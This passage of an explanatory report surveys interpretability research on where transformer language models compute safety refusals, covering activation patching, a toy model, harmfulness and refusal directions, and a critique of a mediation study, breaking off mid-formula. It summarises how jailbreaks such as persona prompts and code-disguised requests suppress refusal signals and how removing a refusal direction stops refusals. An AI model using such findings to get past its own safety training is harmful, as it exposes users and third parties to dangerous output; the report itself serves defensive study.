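# Where safety refusals are computed in a transformer: late MLP blocks, early attention and the residual stream

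## How a transformer builds its answer, and what activation patching measures

Chatbots run on large language models, neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, so someone who asks for help with a bomb gets a reply that opens with "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that". The network computes a refusal from the request, just as it would compute a recipe or a poem. This report is about where in the network that computation happens.

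Where a transformer computes refusals is a question in mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Experiments by several groups have given different answers. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between models, and some comes from the ambiguity of the word "where". A transformer's components all add to one running sum, so a refusal can have more than one location, depending on which question an experiment tests.

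### From tokens to an answer

A transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which becomes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The network assigns each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors in sequence. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still study, has 12 layers, and GPT-2 XL has 48.

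Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block brings information into a token's vector from the vectors of other tokens, though only from earlier ones, never from later ones. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron; "feed-forward block" is another name) then transforms each token's vector separately, with no input from the others. In symbols:

x' = x + attention(x)

x'' = x' + MLP(x')

Here x is one token's vector as it enters the layer, and x'' is the vector passed to the next layer. Attention also depends on earlier tokens, which the shorthand attention(x) leaves out. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) writes out that dependence but omits the layer normalisation that rescales a vector before a block uses it.

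What matters in both lines is the plus sign. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it. The running sum for a token is its residual stream; the vector that an attention block adds is an attention update, and the vector that an MLP block adds is an MLP update. After L layers a token's final vector is therefore

x_final = embedding + (attention update 1 + MLP update 1) + … + (attention update L + MLP update L)

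where the embedding is the vector the token started with. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced this way of looking at transformers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel: every block takes its input from it and adds its output back, so any block can influence any later one, adjacent or not.

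The terms of the sum depend on each other, so we can't locate the source of a refusal just by measuring how strongly the final vector favours it and dividing the credit among the terms. The MLP update in layer 20, for example, is a function of everything that layers 1 to 19 have added, so changing an early term changes most of the later ones too. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) note in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* that an experimenter can isolate and alter a single block because the updates add, but that removing a block can make others compensate because the blocks form an ordered chain.

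To choose the next token, the network takes only the last token's final vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The network then appends the chosen token to the text and runs again. The position of most interest for a refusal is therefore the answer boundary, the token immediately before the first visible word of the answer. Anything the network has computed about the request must reach this position to affect that first word.

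Two kinds of model recur in this research. A base model has had only the first round of training, on large amounts of text, and continues whatever text it receives. An instruction-tuned or chat model has been trained further to follow instructions, and usually to refuse harmful ones. It receives the user's words inside a template. One marker opens the user's turn, and more markers follow the instruction, the last of which opens the assistant's reply. The markers after the instruction are the same for harmful and harmless requests. Because they come after the instruction, attention can carry information about it into their vectors, which is why Arditi and colleagues concentrated their measurements there.

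### Replacing one value and watching the output

Inspecting a vector in a running network can show what information it carries, but not whether the network uses that information. Testing that requires changing the vector. The standard method is activation patching, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, in which researchers run the model on one prompt while replacing a chosen internal value with the value from another run.

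*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs of a model. In the first, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and researchers store its internal values. In the second, it processes "The Colosseum is in" and they record the output, which should favour "Rome". In the third, they run the Colosseum prompt again but overwrite one internal value with the stored value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", the overwritten value carried the difference between the two landmarks. Researchers then repeat the third run for every layer or block and plot the results. A sensible control is to follow the same procedure without replacing anything and check that the output is unchanged, as *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) does in its experiments on prohibitions that backfire.

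Researchers have not settled on names for the runs. Lincroft and colleagues call the run that supplies the value the "source". *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which applies the method to refusals, uses "source" for the run that receives the value. The terms "donor run" and "recipient run" avoid this confusion.

Four choices define any such experiment, and each can change the answer.

An experimenter can replace a token's entire residual stream at some depth, a single attention or MLP update, the output of one attention head (each attention block has several running in parallel), or a single neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with the residual stream and then moving to finer pieces. Some researchers replace several neighbouring MLP updates together. Zhang and Nanda found that this gives a more pronounced peak than patching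 the layers one at a time and adding up the effects, so a sharp peak in a plot can be partly due to the number of layers patched together.

Researchers also choose which tokens to patch. They might patch only the last token, the word that makes the request harmful, or every token in the prompt. Patching between different prompts requires their token positions to correspond. "How do I make a bomb?" and "How do I make a cake?" may line up token for token, but two requests drawn at random from a harmful and a harmless dataset generally will not.

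The choice of donor prompt matters because a patch can only reveal components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the same Colosseum sentence. A donor prompt about the Louvre reveals the components that process the landmark, while one in Italian reveals those that process the language. In refusal experiments, a harmless donor that also differs from the harmful prompt in topic, length or tone will expose components that track those features.

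Some experimenters corrupt the original prompt with random noise instead of using a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches on GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the effect of the MLP blocks peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped the subject for a similar one, the peak largely disappeared. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend swapping. They do not call the noise results illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave clearer results. The choice of method can therefore change which layers a researcher identifies as important, even when the model and task are the same.

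The last step is to score the patch's effect. An experimenter could let the model write its whole reply and judge whether it refused, or compare the logits of two competing words. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* takes the difference between the logits of the most probable refusal token and the most probable compliance token. Its recipient run has a harmful prompt and its donor run has a harmless one. The paper rescales the difference so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it brought the output all the way to that of the harmless prompt. This score has to be taken at the point in the reply where the model starts to refuse or comply. One training variant of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B opened its replies with a block of reasoning, which the researchers had to remove before they could identify a refusal or compliance token.

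Heimersheim and Nanda favour logit differences because the final vector is a sum of updates and a logit difference is very nearly a linear function of it, so each update adds its own amount to the score. With probabilities, an update that raises a logit by 2 may add 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting probability. With a yes-or-no score, which is cruder still, all the credit can go to whichever component pushes the total over the threshold. Logit differences can also mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model lowers the favoured word's logit, which may look like a meaningful effect.

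### Direct and total, necessary and sufficient

The theory behind patching is causal mediation analysis, which *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought to language models. The paper borrows an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a drug acts on a disease but also gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also acts on the disease. The drug's total effect is the whole change it causes in the patient's health. Its indirect effect is the part caused by the aspirin, and its direct effect is what would remain if the patient's aspirin intake stayed as it was without the drug.

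In a language model, the prompt corresponds to the drug and an internal component to the aspirin. Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse said that", after which GPT-2 gave "he" 0.14 times the probability of "she". With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13. They measured the indirect effect through a neuron by keeping the original sentence and setting only that neuron to the value it would have had with "man". They measured the direct effect by changing the sentence and holding the neuron at its original value. The two effects added up to roughly the total effect of changing the sentence, which surprised them because nothing guarantees this in a nonlinear network.

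One can also start from the component instead of the prompt. A block's direct contribution is what its update adds to the output score by itself, while later blocks go on adding exactly what they added before. Its total effect includes the changes that it causes in those later blocks. An ordinary patch measures the total effect, because everything downstream of the patch gets recomputed. (The same number is the prompt's indirect effect through that block. The two vocabularies describe one measurement from different ends.)

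Patching can be done in two directions. If putting harmless values into a run on a harmful prompt removes the refusal, the replaced component was necessary for it, at least in that run. If putting harmful values into a run on a harmless prompt produces a refusal, the component was sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda call these noising and denoising, respectively, and stress that they are not symmetric.

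Suppose a model refuses only if one component detects a dangerous subject and another detects a request for instructions. Removing either signal stops the refusal, but supplying only one doesn't cause it, so the test for necessity finds both components and the test for sufficiency misses them. If the model instead has two detectors of danger, either of which can trigger a refusal on its own, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so only the test for sufficiency finds them.

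The test for sufficiency is also biased towards later components. A late layer's value in the donor run was computed from correct inputs from every earlier layer, so patching it into the recipient run brings in the results of all that earlier work. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which an early attention head copies "Nobel" to the next token and a later neuron detects the combination. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", even though the neuron would never have fired without the head. This bias is relevant to any finding about late components, such as the 2026 claim that late MLP blocks drive harmful output.

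The two kinds of test can point to different layers for the same component. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data instead of text. On a simple multiplication task, knocking out one attention head's output did the most damage at layer 0, but restoring it helped most at layer 6.

Arditi and colleagues claim that a single direction in the residual stream is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. They calculated this direction as the difference between average vectors on harmful and harmless instructions, and tested it in 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. The models refused far fewer harmful requests when the direction was removed, and refused harmless ones when it was added. This is strong evidence about which signal matters, but it doesn't show which layers compute refusal,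 because the direction was removed at every layer and token at once. Something smaller might also be sufficient, as Siu and colleagues point out about the sets of components they identify.

### A toy model

A network small enough to work through by hand illustrates these distinctions. It has three layers, and each token's residual stream is a single number. The prompt is a request such as "How do I make a bomb?" or "How do I make a cake?", followed by a marker that opens the reply. The two tokens that matter are the object ("bomb" or "cake") and the marker. The object's residual stream starts at h, its harmfulness, which is 1 for "bomb" and 0 for "cake". The marker's starts at 0 in both cases.

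Layer 1 does nothing. In layer 2, the attention block copies the object token's value to the last token, so its update there is h. In layer 3, the MLP block adds three times the last token's value, an update of 3h. The refusal score is the last token's final value:

score = h + 3h = 4h

The harmful prompt scores 4 and the harmless prompt scores 0. We then patch values from the harmless run into the harmful run, which is the recipient.

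| Harmless value patched into the harmful run | Score | Amount removed |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens' residual streams, at any depth | 0 | 4 |
| Last token's residual stream, before layer 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Last token's residual stream, after layer 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Object token's residual stream, before layer 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Object token's residual stream, after layer 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Layer 2 attention update | 0 | 4 |
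| Layer 3 MLP update | 1 | 3 |
| Layer 2 attention update, with the original MLP update restored | 3 | 1 |

The rows for single tokens show the information about harm moving from the object token to the last token in layer 2. Before that layer, only the object token holds the information. Replacing the last token's value at that point changes nothing, because attention will still copy the 1 from "bomb". After layer 2, the last token has its own copy, so the object token's value no longer affects the score.

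Replacing the attention update removes all 4 points. This includes the 1 point that attention adds directly and the 3 that the MLP block adds, because the block now multiplies 0 instead of 1. Replacing the MLP update removes 3 points and leaves the 1 that attention added. So attention accounts for 100% of the refusal and the MLP block for 75%, a total of 175%.

The shares sum to more than 100% because the two blocks work in series, so the three points that the MLP block adds count towards both its own share and that of the attention block, which supplied its input. If the MLP block multiplied by k instead of 3, attention's share would still be 100% and the MLP's share would be k/(1 + k), so their sum would approach 200% as k grows. With more blocks in the chain, the sum can go higher. Shares can also be negative. If the MLP block instead subtracted half the last token's value, patching its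 update would raise the refusal score from 0.5 to 1. Zhang and Nanda warn that probability scores can overlook such components.

The last row of the table isolates attention's direct contribution. It replaces the attention update but keeps the MLP update at 3, its value in the unpatched harmful run, so the MLP update can't respond to the change. Only 1 point disappears. Counted this way, attention contributes 1 point (25%) and the MLP block 3 (75%), and the shares do add up to 100%.

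The main cause of the refusal depends on how it is measured. It is the MLP block by direct contribution, the attention block by total effect, and the word "bomb" if someone patches whole tokens at the start of the network. All three answers are correct, even though the network has only two working parts. Reports about real models can disagree in the same way without either being wrong.

When a yes-or-no score replaces the running total, whether a component counts as necessary or sufficient also depends on the threshold. Suppose the toy model refuses whenever its score exceeds 0.5. Without the MLP update, the harmful prompt still scores 1 and the model refuses, so the update is not necessary. Patching the update into the harmless run gives a score of 3 and a refusal, so it is sufficient. With a threshold of 3.5, the same update in the same network is necessary but not sufficient.

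In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) measured something close to the last row of the table in a real model, GPT-2 XL. They gave it sentences to complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and added noise to the subject, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. Then restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP updates recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention updates recovered 1.6.

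Then they repeated the test with the MLP updates at that token frozen at their blurred values, so the restored vector could not act through them. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Freezing the attention blocks produced no such pattern. Unlike the plain patch, this comparison suggests that early vectors at the subject token matter because of what the MLP blocks in the middle layers compute from them. Zhang and Nanda's doubts about noise still apply to how sharply the effect peaks.

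### Replacing a whole layer

The first row of the toy table holds for every standard transformer. If an experimenter replaces the residual streams of all tokens at any one layer with the donor's, the model must produce the donor's output.

Each block after the patched layer computes its update only from the residual streams and fixed weights. If all the streams at layer 10 come from the donor run, layer 11 receives the donor's inputs and produces the donor's outputs, as does every layer after it, so the recipient prompt no longer affects the answer. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived and tested this result in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. Their donor prompt asked for the capital of Australia, and their recipient prompt asked what language people speak in France. When they patched SmolLM2-135M at any of its 30 layers, the model answered "Canberra" and its output probabilities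 matched the donor's exactly. The match was also exact at all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

The guarantee covers only the next token. In a longer reply, each new token also passes through the early layers, where it can still pick up information from the recipient prompt unless the experimenter patches the new positions too.

The architecture therefore makes a plot of whole-layer patches a flat line at 100%. Gupta and colleagues replaced the full residual stream of their table-reading model layer by layer, recovered about 100% of the prediction each time, and described this as consistent with "a highly distributed representation". As the toy model shows, the result is equally consistent with a model that does all its computation in one layer.

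Patching helps show at which layer information moves when the patch leaves out some token positions. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) shows this in a trained model that matches options to their descriptions. The experimenters swapped the names of the options, then copied residual streams from the original run into the swapped run. Copying the name tokens alone restored 0.93 of the original margin at layer 12, 0.90 at layer 15, 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20 and none at layer 24. Copying the names, the option markers and the descriptions together restored at least 0.86 at every layer. The information had moved to other tokens, as it does in layer 2 of the toy model, and the effect of a patch that covers both the old and new positions changes little when this happens.

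Even when only the last token is patched, the results at both ends of the network are known in advance. The last token of a chat prompt is the same template marker in both runs, so swapping its vector before the first layer has no effect. After the final layer, that vector alone determines the next word, so swapping it reproduces the other run's prediction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore treats the final layer only as a check on the procedure. In its experiments, on networks with state-space and convolution layers, patching the final layer recovered exactly 100% of the difference. The informative result came from one layer earlier, where patching recovered 97.5% on one task and 98.4% on another.

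The curve for the last token must therefore start at zero and end at 100% in any chat model, for any behaviour. Models can differ only in how the curve rises between those points. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how a Llama model counts forward through the days of the week. The number of days to add reached the last token at layer 15, and the resulting weekday was present there from about layer 18. The experimenters tracked the two quantities separately, so they could distinguish the arrival of the number from the appearance of the answer. A single refusal score can't be used to make this kind of distinction. In the toy model, the last-token curve jumps from 0 to 100% at layer 2, when harmfulness arrives, although three quarters of the refusal score is added to the sum at layer 3.

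## Where harmfulness is readable: token positions and early attention heads

In 2023, Arditi and Obeso tried to locate refusal by patching activations in Llama-2-7b-chat, a 32-layer chat model from Meta, before they and their colleagues isolated the refusal direction. They wrote 32 prompts that asked how to make something. Half named a harmful object, such as a bomb or a virus, and half named a harmless one, such as a pie or a teddy bear, with the wording otherwise unchanged. They padded the prompts so that the tokens lined up, and scored each run by the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". They patched activations from the harmful runs into the harmless runs, so the experiment tested which activations are sufficient for a refusal.

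Patching one token's residual stream at one layer at a time showed that, as in the toy model, early layers mattered at the object token and late layers at the last token. But patching a template token between the two at layers 5 to 15 also raised the refusal score. This token is an opening bracket in the marker that closes the user's turn, and it is identical in every prompt.

When Arditi and Obeso patched the bracket's vector at layer 9, the model refused to explain how to make a pie, grouping pie with "any other harmful or illegal item". This suggests that the vector carried the donor prompt's harmfulness but not its subject.

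Most of this signal reached the bracket through attention updates in layers 5 to 10. Arditi and Obeso patched the heads in those layers one by one and picked out six. When they patched only those six, the model offered to help with the pie but warned against illegal ingredients. When they doubled the six heads' outputs, the model refused outright, and it also refused requests about fishing rods, quilts and poems. They found four such heads again under every prompt template they tried.

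The six heads were therefore sufficient for a refusal, at least at double strength, but not necessary. Arditi and Obeso later said that patching or ablating them (removing their contribution) on harmful prompts did not stop the model from refusing. The earlier example of a model with two detectors of danger behaves the same way. But subtracting the heads' average signal from the residual stream could suppress refusals, because it counteracts the signal whichever component wrote it, while removing the six heads takes away only their share.

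In OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model from the Allen Institute for AI, far more than six heads write the refusal signal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, examined what writes this signal into a template token just before the reply. The strongest head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' refusal-specific contribution, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. MLP blocks supplied 38% of everything written at that token.

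### Two signals at two positions

A vector that makes a model refuse to give a pie recipe could represent "this request is harmful" or just "refuse", and the 2023 map doesn't show which. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. They compared the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction with the residual stream at the answer boundary. Only template markers lie between these tokens, but the models refused harmful instructions much less often when the markers were missing, which suggests that part of the refusal forms there.

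Requests that a model handles correctly can't be used to tell harmfulness from refusal, because the model refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at its mistakes, the harmful requests that it answered and the harmless requests that it refused. At the last instruction token, these requests lay closer to other requests of the same kind, harmful or harmless. At the answer boundary, they grouped instead by whether the model had refused them.

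They raise an objection to their own result, which is that the answer boundary may also encode harmfulness, and the model may answer some harmful requests because it misjudges them. To test this, they used steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream during a run. They computed the harmfulness direction as the difference between the average vectors for harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token, and took the refusal direction from the answer boundary. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, and for these two it was around 0.1 in Llama 2.

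Steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not separate the two. Zhao and colleagues then added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so recognising harm now called for a word of agreement. They call this the reply-inversion task. Zhao and colleagues describe these outcomes:

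| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

In the last and most telling result, adding the refusal direction led the model to answer that a request to make a bomb could not cause harm. A vector that represented harmfulness should have left the answer as "Certainly". The refusal direction seems to have made a negative word more likely, regardless of what that word meant in context.

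A reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test is the rate of "No" answers, and said that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words directly. The same problem affects any experiment that scores refusal by the logits of a few words, as the 2023 map did. Such a score can identify components that promote "Sorry" without showing that they are involved in a decision to decline.

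Reblitz-Richardson repeated the inversion test on newer models. Steering along a harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But the Llama result failed a control that compared the harm direction with random vectors of the same length. In that control, the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them towards "safe". The causal evidence for a separate harmfulness signal is therefore stronger in Qwen than in Llama 3.1.

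Other evidence for the separation comes from jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safety training. Zhao and colleagues found that some of them lowered the refusal signal while leaving much of the harmfulness signal in place. Retraining a model to accept harmful instructions also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. Zhao and colleagues then built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by the cluster its vector falls into. On persuasion-based jailbreaks that had got past the model's refusals, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time using Qwen2's vectors, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

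### How the two signals change with depth

The two directions are more distinct in some layers than in others. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The cosine similarity between the directions peaked around layer 12 and was lowest in the late layers, from about 20 to 28.

The two directions come from the same prompts but different tokens, so a low cosine similarity might reflect the change of token rather than a difference between harmfulness and refusal. Chua and colleagues also took a pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies, and these are evidence against that explanation. At layer 27, the harmfulness directions from prompt and reply were similar, as were the two refusal directions, while harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular. At layer 12, all four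 directions lay close to a single axis.

They also measured where successful jailbreaks fall along the two directions at layer 27. Prompts that gave the model a persona left the harmfulness reading high and lowered the refusal reading. Requests disguised as code lowered both. An automated rewriting method lowered the harmfulness reading but raised the refusal reading, and the model complied anyway. So a high refusal reading does not guarantee a refusal, at least at that layer and token. As the model wrote its harmful replies, the harmfulness reading rose again, strongly for the persona and rewriting attacks and more weakly for the code attack.

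HARC is a training method that teaches a model to activate both directions together on harmful requests. It cut the average success rate of attacks by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The training also included examples of explicit refusals, so these reductions don't isolate the effect of linking the directions.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a sharper separation in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so nearly every layer has many small MLPs instead of one large one, and each token passes through only a few of them. Kompella and Mahajan computed a harm axis from harmful and harmless prompts, and a refusal axis from the difference between generations in which the model refused and generations in which it complied. The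 absolute cosine similarity between the two axes was at most 0.10 at every layer.

This seems to conflict with the single shared axis at layer 12 in Llama, but the two teams define refusal differently. Chua and colleagues compare harmful with harmless prompts at the answer boundary, so their refusal direction also includes any harmfulness information that has reached that token. Kompella and Mahajan sort generations by what the model did and measure the difference at the model's verdict, after the reasoning. Their axes therefore differ in meaning and are measured at distant tokens, which may account for some of the gap.

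The harm axis in Sarvam-30B was nearly the same in every language at layer 11, with an average cosine of 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. The model still complied more often with harmful requests in the Indian languages, so a missing harm signal does not explain those failures.

Steering showed that this signal can influence refusals when it is added repeatedly. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm axis once, at layer 10, a readout at that layer showed that refusal words had become more likely, but the effect had vanished by the final layer. When they added it again for every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. A random vector of the same length restored about 13% of refusals.

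Repeated steering restored 93% of refusals at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. One interpretation of this drop is that the model commits to refusing or complying around layers 11 and 12. But some decline is unavoidable, because a vector perpendicular to the refusal direction can cause a refusal only through the blocks after it, and fewer blocks remain at later layers.

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) fitted the axis that best separated harmful from harmless prompts at each layer of four models, then measured the cosine similarity between that axis and the last token's vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity stayed near zero until about layer 8, then climbed steadily to about 0.4 or more for harmful prompts but stayed flat or fluctuated for harmless ones. They report the same pattern in Mistral-7B, OLMo2-7B and Qwen3-8B. The rise began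 at about layer 7 for jailbreaks and layer 19 for requests involving social stereotypes.

Every layer has its own axis, so such a curve doesn't follow one signal as it grows and isn't a record of the model gradually detecting that a request is harmful. The cosine is low whenever the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is small compared with the rest of the vector, even if that difference is reliable. Harmfulness can therefore be readable where the cosine is near zero.

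Much of what a classifier needs to spot a harmful request is in the words themselves. In the same paper, a baseline linear classifier that used only Llama's embedding layer, before any attention or MLP block had run, reached an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) of 79.0 on eight sets of test prompts. A detector that used the whole trajectory reached 86.3.

### From readable to used

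A probe can succeed because the model has represented harmfulness, or because harmful prompts tend to contain certain words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried to separate these explanations with prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. The probes clearly did better than predictions based on the words alone. On an independent set of prompts, they lost much of that advantage and flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

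A probe may correctly detect harmfulness using information that the model does not use to refuse. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) finds that harmfulness is already readable in base models and that early attention updates make it easier to read. Codestral-Mamba-7B, a code model with only light safety training, is a more extreme case. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a probe separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly at its best layer and nearly as well at most others, yet the model rarely refused. Amplifying a refusal direction made the model's output break down without ever producing a refusal.

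That model has no attention blocks, but the gap also appears in models that have them. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that the layers where a refusal direction is easiest to read are not the ones where it has most causal influence. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows something similar for a probe that reads whether statements are true. Its experiments split the probe's direction into smaller features and removed some of them. Alignment with the probe was a poor guide to which features affected behaviour. Selecting features by how active they were as well as by alignment flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as selecting by alignment alone.

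Reblitz-Richardson tested more directly what refusal depends on. In OLMo-3-7B, a probe read moral content with 100% accuracy at all 25 training stages examined. For the patching experiment, Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of closely matched requests that called for opposite moral judgments. He copied values from one request to the other at the template token before the reply, and measured the change along the refusal and moral-judgment directions. He then limited the patch to the strongest 1, 3, 8 or 16 directions of moral content. The table gives the share of the full patch's effect that remained.

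| Directions of moral content patched | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of effect on moral judgment | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Share of effect on refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

As the patch included more moral directions, its effect on judgment kept growing, but its effect on refusal stopped growing after three. Patching a single harm direction had 0.33 of the full effect on refusal, at least as much as patching all 16 moral directions together. The refusal signal therefore responded to only a small part of the moral information readable in the model.

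The evidence for this contrast is not strong. The confidence interval for the difference between the two effects included zero (−0.07 to 0.39). OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a separate test, and the experiment measured movement along an internal direction, not actual refusals. Llama-3.1-8B behaved differently in the same kind of test. At layer 12, patching the moral content produced 0.85 of the full effect on refusal and 0.79 on judgment, while patching the harm direction alone produced 0.59. Refusal may depend on different things in different models, even when a probe can read the same things in all of them.

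### When the last token gives the answer away

The most awkward result for probes comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), in which Chang, Kuo and colleagues compared billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs, three on each of 25 datasets. They gave all the models the same safety training. They then computed a harm direction for each model as Zhao and colleagues had, at the last token of the instruction, which Zhao and colleagues had identified with harmfulness. They measured how much of the variation in prompts' positions along that direction depended on which token came last.

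In 71 of the 75 runs, the last token explained 97% to 99% of the variation. In the other four, it explained only 3% to 5%. The prompts used to compute the direction may explain the high figures. Of the harmful instructions, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, so a direction meant to capture harmfulness could have captured whether an instruction ended with punctuation. Chang and colleagues could not determine what the direction represented in the four exceptions.

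The same confound could have produced the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found earlier. If most harmful instructions in a dataset lack a final full stop, they will group together at their last token whether or not the model refuses them, which is the pattern Zhao and colleagues took as a sign of harmfulness. Whether this happened depends on the punctuation in their prompts. The harmfulness direction from Chua and colleagues needs the same check, because they took their harmful prompts from AdvBench, one of the collections that Chang and colleagues used.

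Punctuation is a less plausible explanation for the reply-inversion results, because there is no obvious reason why adding a signal for a missing full stop would make a model answer that a cake recipe could cause harm. The steering tests are therefore better evidence for a separate harmfulness signal than the clusters are, despite the failed control in Llama 3.1.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether either direction helps explain which prompts a model refuses. They compared pairs of models from different pretraining runs on the same data to see whether the one with the higher reading on a prompt also refused it more often. The correlation was 0.575 for the refusal direction at the answer boundary in layer 13 of 16, but never exceeded 0.14 in absolute value for the harm direction.

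The last word of the instruction also explained 19% to 57% of the variation along the refusal direction, but removing its influence left that direction's correlation with refusals almost unchanged, at 0.580. After the same correction, readings along the harm direction still had an average correlation of 0.74 between models from different runs in the 21 datasets without an exceptional run, so the harm direction carried some information about the prompts beyond their final token.

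## The mediation study that traced harmful output to late MLP blocks

A signal at the answer boundary can track refusals closely without showing which blocks produced it. In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (April 2026), Ganguli and Moraffah used causal mediation analysis to look for the responsible blocks. They patched whole layers, single attention and MLP blocks, small groups of neurons and groups of tokens in six models. They concluded that harmful output comes from failures in late MLP blocks, not from attention, and that a few neurons in the last layer act as a gate that lets a harmful answer through or stops it.

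The mediation study's results suggest that late MLP blocks affect the next word more than attention blocks do, but it is much less clear that this has anything to do with refusing or complying.

### Six models and matched prompts

The six models have 1 to 7 billion parameters and 16 to 36 layers. Three are Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba (3B, 7B and 7B-Instruct) and three are Llama-3.2 models from Meta (1B, 3B and one instruction-tuned version). The list of models gives the instruction-tuned Llama as 1B-Instruct, but the plots show 3B-Instruct. Four of the models are base models, which were not trained to refuse.

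The prompts are a modified version of AdvBench, which Ganguli and Moraffah credit to *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024). A language model turned each harmful instruction into a harmless one by changing a few keywords. For example, "Write a tutorial on how to make an bomb" became "Write a tutorial on how to make a book", and a request to teach children to use firearms became one about computers.

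Parallel wording removes many irrelevant differences, but not the difference in topic. A bomb differs from a book in more than its harmfulness, and a patch transfers all of those differences at once. One pair comes closer to isolating harm, because one version asks for a script that can "exploit" software vulnerabilities and the other asks for a script that can "identify" them.

In every experiment, the donor run used the harmless prompt and the recipient run used the harmful one. The patches therefore test which components are necessary for the output on the harmful prompt, whatever that output was.

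### A score that ignores which words change

Ganguli and Moraffah measured the effect of a patch on the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The distance between two sets of probabilities, P and Q, is the sum of the differences over every token w in the vocabulary:

|P − Q| = Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|

This is called the L1 distance. It is 0 when the two sets are identical and 2 when they share no tokens at all. The indirect effect (IE) of a component is the amount by which patching it reduces the distance to the harmless output:

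IE = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_patched − P_harmless|

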